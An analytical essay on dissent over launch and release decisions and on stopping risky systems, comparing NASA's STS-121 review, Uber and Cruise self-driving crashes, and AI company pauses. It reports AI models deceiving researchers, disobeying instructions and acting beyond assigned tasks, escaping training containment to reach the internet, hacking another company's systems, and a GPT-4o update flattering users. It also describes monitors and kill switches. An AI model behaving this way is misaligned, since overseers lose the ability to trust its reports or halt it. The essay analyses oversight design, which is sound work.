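The flight readiness review ended on 17 June. Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR that about 20 senior officials voted and that two, O'Connor and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted no. Others shared their concern. Bergin (2006) reported in *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* that a safety panel at Marshall expected the ramps to shed foam four times during the launch. But Bill Gerstenmaier, who polled the board, said the engineers had no united position.

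Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. O'Connor and Scolese signed the certificate, but each wrote by hand above his signature that he was no-go and that he did not object to the agency going ahead. O'Connor saw no point in appealing further because Griffin, who would have heard the appeal, had sat through the review and formally accepted the risk. Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch* reported that O'Connor also told the Associated Press he wouldn't resign, since he didn't think the astronauts' lives were in danger.

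### Griffin's reasons

O'Connor's figure gives a rough estimate of the danger on a single flight. If the chance $p$ of a catastrophe is the same each time, then

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.5,\qquad p\approx0.007,$$

or about 1 in 145. Over the 17 or so flights the shuttle had left, this adds up to about 11%. Griffin wanted to use the old ramps for only a few flights, so the risk he accepted was closer to 2%.

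Griffin thought "probable" was the wrong word. In SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), he pointed out that the shuttle had flown 114 times without an ice-frost ramp causing the loss of an orbiter. This was weak evidence, because if the engineers were right, the chance of 114 flights without such a loss was still $0.5^{1.14}\approx0.45$. Managers had also relied on past safe flights when they judged the risk from the O-rings and from the foam that destroyed Columbia.

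Griffin's better evidence was the size of the foam pieces. The models predicted bigger pieces than NASA had ever seen in photographs of its tanks, so they probably overestimated the danger. Griffin admitted that this mismatch also meant NASA didn't fully understand the foam.

The space station mattered more than either argument because the astronauts could stay there if foam damaged Discovery. The station could support everyone aboard for about 82 days, and NASA expected to be able to launch Atlantis to fetch the astronauts on 21 August, about seven weeks after Discovery's planned launch. O'Connor therefore thought the risk of losing the crew was acceptable, but not the risk of losing the shuttle.

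Griffin went further and said he was not taking a crew risk. He was exaggerating, because the rescue could have failed. Atlantis, the rescue shuttle, would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor conceded that NASA would have had to think hard before launching it. But even if the rescue had only an 80% chance of working, the chance that ramp foam would kill the crew would have been about 1 in 700.

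Delay also had drawbacks. NASA wanted to launch in daylight to photograph the tank and learn how the foam behaved. Griffin said a pause of more than a few months would mean waiting until the following spring. The government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and he didn't want to make up the lost time by rushing the last flights to the space station. He accepted that NASA was "playing the odds", and argued that taxpayers paid it to do so.

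Launching was defensible, and so were the two votes against it. O'Connor and Scolese judged whether the ramps met NASA's standard, while Griffin had to decide whether to fly with ramps that didn't.

### Why the objectors could keep saying no

Before Challenger, Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. That gave the company something close to a veto, so the launch could go ahead only if Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation.

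Griffin didn't need his advisors to agree with him. "Advisors advise," he told reporters, and he said he had not tried to sway anybody. O'Connor and Scolese could therefore keep disagreeing, and the certificate recorded their disagreement. Two days after the review, they repeated their position in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006). They still wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before launching, but they believed the crew could return safely and that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

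The decision also reached the right level. Hale considered the risk too high for a programme manager to accept alone, so he referred it to Griffin. O'Connor voted no partly to make sure the head of the agency would decide. In 1986, Mulloy and Reinartz had kept the objection at Level III.

Hale and the launch director, Mike Leinbach, both said people spoke far more freely at this review than before Columbia, though both men had helped to run the process. Soon afterwards, a few days before the launch, Charles Camarda lost his job as head of engineering at Johnson, which may have discouraged other engineers from speaking up. Camarda, who would later criticise the Artemis II heat shield, had refused to give up his place on the Mission Management Team and wrote to colleagues that he had been fired, according to Pearlman (2006), in *NASA JSC's Head of Engineering Re-Assigned Days Before STS-121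 Launch*.

In *Statement to the Press by Charles Camarda*, which NASA's press office distributed, Camarda supported the engineers' position at the review. He blamed his reassignment on a disagreement with the centre's director about management style, and said he would still serve on the mission team. He did not claim he lost the job for objecting to the launch, but other engineers could easily have drawn that conclusion.

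### What the safe landing showed

Discovery returned safely, but as with Artemis II, this was very likely whoever was right.

The pictures of the tank are more useful. A camera recorded at least five pieces of foam coming off, beginning about three minutes into the flight, Spaceflight Now reported. By then the shuttle was above the dense air that slows loose foam so sharply that the shuttle can hit it hard. NASASpaceflight's *Images of tank show little damage* (2006) reported that the ice-frost ramps stayed intact. Some foam beside one of them came off, but it weighed less than the quarter pound NASA allowed for that area, according to a NASA fact sheet (2016).

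The Marshall panel had expected the ramps to lose foam, and so had Gerstenmaier, who favoured launching, so the ramps did better than people on either side had predicted. This is some evidence for Griffin's view that the models were too pessimistic, but it comes from one tank.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI weighed a much vaguer objection in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers felt the new version behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

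The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but also fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them asked it for personal advice.

OpenAI explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

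Before the release, the model did well in automated tests. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The doubts came from what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a model at length to get a feel for it. These testers did not specifically warn about sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process had no test for it.

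OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought its biggest mistake was overruling the expert testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results (Willison, 2025).

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up and then judged it partly by how often users gave it one. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on it. The expert testers were less likely to be fooled because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

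It is still hard to say that OpenAI should have cancelled the update because testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account of the mistake it did not say how often testers had similar doubts about the others. If they felt uneasy about most updates, their unease was a poor warning. But OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days while the testers worked out what bothered them and someone wrote a test for it.

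OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when staff can't measure the problem precisely and users like the model. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

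These changes give a tester's doubts much more weight. But OpenAI didn't explain who decides whether a doubt is serious enough to block a launch, or promise the tester an answer. In its account of the April update, OpenAI wrote "We decided to launch" without naming the person who approved it, which is much less informative than a NASA certificate with two handwritten objections on it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

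In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the way it behaved. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. During internal tests, however, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The Wall Street Journal reported these details, which Gangwar (2026) summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The New York Times also reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

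After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a launch. The decision is consistent with that promise, but OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems two months earlier, so it knew what could happen when a model goes beyond its task. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose commercially by waiting, because it had plenty of new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before.

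The warning was also easier to act on than the one about GPT-4o because it came from test results, whereas testers who feel that something is off have to argue against good scores. OpenAI announced only the outcome, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone senior wanted to release the model anyway.

### Models that staff think nobody should release

In November 2026, Mills reported broader objections from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who had doubts about unreleased models. The models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, but others told Mills that the companies should stop training new models altogether. One researcher argued that models smarter than the people who made them would be able to trick those people, and that many existing protections would then stop working. Several employees thought executives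 had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Both replies are evidence of some caution, but a company can slow its releases and still intend to release every model eventually, which is what some of the employees objected to.

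An employee who thinks that no model above a certain level should ever be released has no single decision to dispute and no meeting at which to vote, and executives can postpone their answer until a particular model is ready. O'Connor and Scolese, by contrast, could vote against a launch on 1 July and get a reply from Griffin.

Staff and management can also share the same concerns. Anthropic's head of alignment research, quoting an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

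Keeping the models inside the company might satisfy some of the objectors, but it could suit executives too, because a company can benefit from using a model in its own research without selling it. But if the model stays inside, fewer outsiders get a chance to find its faults.

### The objections nobody hears about

Nobody can tell from these cases how often objectors are right. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o because the update went badly in public. If it had gone well, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention them. Outsiders are also unlikely to hear about an objection if an executive agrees with it and has the problem fixed before release.

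Records of dissent can be sparse even at NASA. After the STS-121 review, a reporter asked whether earlier reviews had produced no-go recommendations. Hale could remember at least one, from a manager responsible for part of the shuttle, but thought such recommendations had been much less frequent in the past.

Uneven publicity can badly distort people's impression of objectors. Suppose a company overrules 50 objections, of which 5 turn out to be right. If the public hears about 4 of those 5 and only 2 of the other 45, two thirds of the objections it knows about were right, compared with 10% of all 50. A manager who has seen all 50 may reasonably take the next objection less seriously than outsiders think is warranted.

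OpenAI and Anthropic may also be unusual. They have published more than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI about how staff can raise concerns, and journalists have reported their internal arguments in detail. Any of these companies could improve the evidence by recording every serious objection to a release, the response to it, and what happened afterwards. Its directors could then check whether executives tend to overrule the people who turn out to be right.

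### A veto or a written answer

One remedy for a biased decision-maker is to give someone responsible for safety a veto. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 models in every 100 are unsafe. The chief executive would release 30% of the unsafe models and needlessly hold back 5% of the safe ones. The head of safety is more cautious and would release only 10% of the unsafe models, but would hold back 20% of the safe ones. If the two judge independently, the results for 100 models are:

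| | Chief executive decides alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models released | 3 | 0.3 |
| Safe models held back | 4.5 | 21.6 |

The veto prevents 2.7 unsafe releases and causes 17.1 needless holds, so it is worth having if an unsafe release does more than about 6.3 times as much harm as a needless hold. An unsafe release would easily do that much harm if the model might help someone kill thousands of people, but it might not if the model is a chatbot that flatters its users for a few days. The veto helps less when both people rely on the same evidence. For example, GPT-4o's good test results could have reassured a head of safety too.

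Griffin argued against requiring everyone to agree. He said that if NASA only made sure nobody was unhappy, it would not need an administrator. His argument doesn't rule out giving one or two people a veto, but he was right that someone has to weigh safety against everything else. If colleagues blame a person for accidents but not for delays, that person has little reason to approve anything risky.

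O'Connor saw this problem in his own profession. In *NASA at 50 Oral History Project* (O'Connor, 2007), he wanted safety engineers to say "yes if" rather than "no because". A "yes if" tells the designers what they would have to change. He later pointed out in *Some Safety Lessons Learned* (O'Connor, 2013) that a crewed spacecraft that met every NASA standard would probably be too heavy to fly, so some waivers are inevitable.

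A veto also gives people a reason to pressure whoever holds it, as NASA's managers did with Thiokol. A head of safety whom the chief executive can fire might give in, as Lund did. An adviser without a veto can be easier to leave alone, as O'Connor and Scolese were.

The alternative is to let one person decide and require that person to answer objections in writing. This worked fairly well for STS-121, but Griffin ran a public agency, explained himself to reporters on the day of the decision, and asked people to point out flaws in his reasoning. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without telling the group why, and the company earns money from a release. A single decision-maker isn't very accountable if few people know that anyone objected.

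NASA's system of technical authorities combines the two approaches. O'Connor explained that a programme manager needs the authorities' agreement on technical requirements but not on cost or schedule. On STS-121, the engineers' rating meant that Hale, who had the most immediate interest in launching, could not accept the risk alone, but Griffin could still accept it despite their objection.

An AI company could do something similar. Its head of safety could block a release by finding that the safeguards fell short of a stated standard, and only the board could overrule that finding. The board would have to answer the objection in writing before the release, and the head of safety could read the answer and correct any mistakes. The company could also require the board's consent to dismiss the head of safety, which would make the veto harder to undermine.

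This would probably be enough for a model that stays on the company's own computers, where a bad decision can often be reversed. OpenAI, for example, restored the old version of GPT-4o a few days after releasing a new one. The case for a veto that even the board can't override is strongest when a company wants to publish a model's weights, because it couldn't reverse the release that way.

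## Stopping after the decision to go

A company can approve a release for good reasons and learn a week later that the decision was wrong. The damage then depends largely on whether anyone can still stop the release.

Under the earlier formula, a company should hold a model back when the chance that it is unsafe is above $D/(D+L)$, where $D$ is the loss from a needless hold and $L$ the loss from an unsafe release. If the company can stop partway, only a share $s$ of the loss happens, and the break-even chance becomes

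$$p=\frac{D}{D+sL}.$$

Suppose again that $L$ is 99 times $D$. With no way to stop, the break-even chance is 1%. If stopping always prevents nine tenths of the harm, it rises to about 9%, so a reliable way to stop can justify an earlier launch. But if the stop fails one time in five, the expected share of the harm that remains is $s=0.8\times0.1+0.2\times1=0.28$, and the break-even chance falls to about 3.5%. A company that wrongly assumes its stop will always work would then release a model with a 5% chance of being unsafe, even though it should hold that model back.

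Somebody also has to notice the problem and be willing to act on it. Uber and Cruise could both stop their cars, but Uber did so only after a death, and Cruise kept its driverless cars running for more than three weeks after a serious crash.

### Uber's test cars

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, tested its cars on public roads with an employee at the wheel to take over when the software made a mistake. At first a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged what the car did. In autumn 2017, Uber moved the logging to a tablet and left one operator in each car. Shortly after the fatal crash, The New York Times reported that some employees had worried that a person alone would find it harder to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving.

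Uber's software needed a lot of supervision. According to the same newspaper, Uber was struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold gap.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in its 2019 report on the crash that the unit had no safety division, no manager responsible for assessing risks, and no formal safety plan. The unit relied on the operator in each car to catch the software's mistakes. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings to see whether the operator was watching the road.

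Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the tests, emailed Uber's executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018. He wrote that the cars were routinely having accidents, usually because of the operators or the software, and that in February a car was damaged nearly every other day. He doubted that Uber had properly vetted and trained all its operators. Among other measures, he proposed putting two people back in each car and cutting the number of cars on the road by about 85%. The Information, a technology news site, published his warning that December.

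Miller proposed a partial stop that would have let Uber continue its research with far fewer cars. Five days is not long to reorganise a test programme, but Uber could have parked the cars while executives considered his email. Instead, it kept them on the road with one operator each.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The Uber car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

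The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for hazards that weren't there. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

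The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, which it traced to the unit's safety culture. It found that removing the second operator had made the weak oversight more dangerous. Miller had identified the operators as a weakness and proposed a remedy that might have prevented the crash, though he did not predict this particular crash in his email.

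### How Uber restarted

The day after the crash, Uber suspended its tests in every city. A week later, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's permission to test in the state. In May, Uber closed its Arizona programme and dismissed about 300 operators.

In July, Uber's cars returned to the streets of Pittsburgh with people driving them. In November, the company published a safety report and asked Pennsylvania to let it resume testing the software. The state authorised the tests in December, nine months after the crash. Uber restarted with two employees in each car, a system that monitored the operator for inattention, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. According to The New York Times, the company planned to begin on a one-mile loop between two of its offices, at no more than 25 miles per hour and never at night or in wet weather.

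The new conditions dealt with the faults that had contributed to the crash, and starting on a slow, short loop limited the harm a remaining fault could cause. Uber could have imposed many of these conditions in March for much less than the nine-month stop cost.

Uber's self-driving work never returned to its former scale. In December 2020 the company agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer, in exchange for shares, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. By then Uber also had commercial reasons to leave, because the pandemic had hurt its ride-hailing business and self-driving research was losing a lot of money.

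### The Cruise crash

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after one collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and the company agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but could not avoid her, and it stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to move out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her.

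The first impact would have been hard for anyone to prevent. But an attentive human driver would have known that a person was under the car and would not have moved it. Pulling over is usually a sensible way for a driverless car to stop after a minor crash, but here it did further harm because the software had misclassified the crash.

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the firm published its report in January 2024. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, had known about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to show a full video and let the officials draw their own conclusions. But internet problems probably interrupted or obscured the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

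Cruise and the DMV disagreed about how much of the video the agency had seen. The DMV said that the footage it was shown ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the second movement from another agency, and that it received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, also left out the dragging. The company showed journalists a video that ended at the impact.

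Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators. Cruise commissioned this investigation into itself, so that finding deserves some caution, though the report was harsh about the company in other respects. Even if the internet trouble was real, someone in each meeting could have said in one sentence that the car had dragged the woman.

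The failures needed different remedies. Cruise could fix how its software responded after a crash, and in November it recalled 950 cars to do so. But a software update couldn't give regulators a reason to trust Cruise's account of the next crash. The omission also affected the decision to stop, because an official who thinks the car stayed still after the impact has much less reason to take the other cars off the road.

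### The end of Cruise's taxi service

After the crash, Cruise kept running driverless cars that might have made the same mistake. The DMV suspended its driverless permits 22 days later, on 24 October, because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars in other states, and in November it also took its supervised cars off the road.

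The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December, Cruise dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise's penalties for the poor disclosure totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company owned by General Motors. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, and $1.5 million to the federal car safety regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, so losing permission to operate was a far greater threat than the fines.

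Cruise restarted gradually in 2024, first with people driving and then with the software driving under supervision. But on 10 December General Motors announced that it would stop funding the taxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Cruise had lost its lead and more than a year of progress because of the crash and the disclosure, and this probably made the business harder to justify. But General Motors might have given up on robotaxis anyway.

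### Waymo's partial stop

A regulator can restrict part of a service without stopping all of it. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction, Fortune reported. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

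This limited the stop to the roads where the fault had shown up. A partial stop is easier to order than a complete one because it does less damage if the worry is mistaken. But it only works if the danger is confined to the part that has stopped. If Waymo's software also misread closures on city streets, a freeway ban would not protect people there.

An AI company can do something similar by turning off a model's access to the internet or restricting its hacking abilities to vetted users. When OpenAI released Astra, it added monitors that automatically halt individual tasks if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get to review the action before the task continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks.

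Letting the user restart a task is convenient, but it gives the decision to someone who wants the task finished and may not understand the danger. The safeguard then depends on how carefully one person is paying attention, as it did with Uber's operators.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and halted the hacking tests. OpenAI then stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, and staff reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

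OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring to more of the work.

Customers kept access to released models during the pause, and some research continued. OpenAI ran smaller training jobs to see how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. When it moved jobs to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. This exception is sensible because stopping all work would also stop the research needed to restart safely.

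The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI wanted more evidence from the smaller runs that its models were aligned, and stricter security for the training environment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

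Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign. According to Axios, she argued that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of choosing a fixed delay. OpenAI did this with its largest run, which it held for new requirements rather than until a set date. But its announcements gave no measurable standard for the evidence of alignment, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI restarted the run because the evidence was good enough or because it had waited as long as it was willing to.

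### The September pause

On 20 September, an experimental OpenAI model working on a research question found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep its training offline and used it to contact a public chatbot.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

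OpenAI's written safety case for this training was partly wrong. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The monitoring worked, but the model could reach the internet. The written assumptions made the case for stopping unusually clear, because staff only had to point out that a condition for continuing no longer held, rather than prove that the model had done serious harm.

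OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as nearly all use of those models with tools. This pause was broader than the one in the summer, which covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others.

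OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reported the two announcements together in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, but OpenAI attributed the pause to the escape on 20 September in its incident report. The company told reporters it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

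OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training. Since then, training jobs have also had to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

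OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped. It planned a fresh run with more work on alignment, although the existing training had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was cautious, because fixing the network alone would not have removed whatever tendency had led the model to look for a way round it. Uber similarly changed both its operators' working conditions and the car's emergency braking.

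### Halting a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's Control Room halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. It addresses the kind of failure that occurred in September. The system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including evaluations, data processing and the attempts a model makes during training. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and the models stop if Control Room goes down.

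That last feature is important because without it a broken stop would leave a model running, as happened on 20 September. Train brakes work on the same principle, coming on automatically when air pressure is lost. But a fault in Control Room can also interrupt safe research, so OpenAI has to keep it reliable or staff will be tempted to bypass it.

People may still take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to its attention. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. At these limits, the total is

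$$30\text{ min}+30\text{ min}+35\text{ s}\approx 61\text{ min},$$

and the technical stop accounts for only about 1% of it. In September, the alert and the acknowledgement took no more than 18 minutes. A working 35-second stop at that point would have ended the run in less than 19 minutes, instead of nearly three hours.

The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, since an alert that nobody can explain leads to a pause. But the half hour for checking also delays any action, just as Uber's car held back its brakes for a second to avoid needless stops. Half an hour may be fine if a model is cheating on a test, but it's a long time if the model is attacking another company's computers. For the most dangerous actions, it makes more sense to stop first and investigate afterwards, as OpenAI now does when it detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

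### Anthropic's delayed training run

A few days before OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic maintained that it didn't need one. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* noted that Anthropic had also softened, in February, its policy's commitment to pausing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

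In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Lotz reported that pretraining would not begin before January (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and presented it as a decision to meet a higher standard.

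Anthropic was therefore delaying the start of a run, while OpenAI had interrupted work in progress. Delaying the start is safer when a company already knows its protections need work, because there is no new model yet that could escape or be stolen. But it doesn't test whether the company can stop a run once it has begun, which is harder because people have already spent money on it and want to see the result. It also doesn't reduce the risks from models Anthropic already has.

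Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half of its lead. Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only 11 days earlier. It therefore also had new investors who might dislike a delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to alignment and safety.

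Critics thought this was far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, especially with China. If they couldn't reach one, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

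The disagreement is mostly about how long the safety problem will take to solve. A six-week delay could make a real difference if a few months of work can fix the main weaknesses. It will hardly help if nobody will know how to align much more capable models for many years, and in that case a company that waits alone may only lose its place to a rival. Amodei also wants laws that block the training or release of models above certain thresholds until safety improves, which would bind rivals too.

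### Who can stop and who can restart

In the driverless-car cases, the companies and the state governments could each stop the cars. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed their own work.

| | Who stopped or delayed it | How quickly | Who decided on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Uber, then Arizona's governor | One day after the crash for Uber, eight for the governor | Uber, with Pennsylvania's authorisation |
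| Cruise, 2023 | California, then Cruise | 22 days after the crash for California, 24 for Cruise | Cruise, with California's permission for its service there |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Immediately after the break-in for the riskiest research jobs | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI's staff, then the company | Under three hours for the affected run, and within five days for the rest | OpenAI |
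| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | Before pretraining began | Anthropic |

An AI company can act faster than a regulator because it sees its own alerts and controls the computers. A government may not know that an unreleased model exists, and officials who do know may depend on the company's account of what happened. Cruise's meetings with officials show that such an account can omit crucial facts, even after a crash on a public street.

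Staff don't need to be senior to stop a job. OpenAI expects the teams that receive an alert to pause the work themselves if they can't clear it. This power is useful for people who might otherwise have to raise objections through several managers. But it covers suspicious activity during research, so an employee who thinks a released model is too dangerous can't use it to withdraw the model.

There is usually more time to think about restarting a run than about stopping it. It makes sense to let many people stop a run, but to require stronger evidence and more people's agreement to restart it. A needless stop may waste a few hours of computing, while a careless restart can repeat the original accident. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases move in this direction by giving several senior leaders a veto over a training run, but those leaders all work for the company that wants the run to continue.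 Uber, by contrast, had to convince Pennsylvania as well as its own executives before it could resume its self-driving tests there.

People deciding on a restart can also define the problem too narrowly. OpenAI's September conditions partly avoided this by requiring the company to look for new gaps as well as close the known one. Writing such conditions before an incident would be better still, because staff would know what evidence to collect during the pause and executives under pressure to resume would find it harder to lower the standard.

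### Why published weights allow no stop

None of these methods works once a company has published a model's weights, because they all depend on controlling the computers that run the model. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, for example, only because the model ran on computers the company controlled.

The developer can delete its own copy, ask websites to take down theirs, and change the licence for future users. These steps may slow the model's spread, but they don't affect copies that people already have, and a person planning a crime is unlikely to respect a licence. Publishing a safer version doesn't help much either, because nobody has to switch to it.

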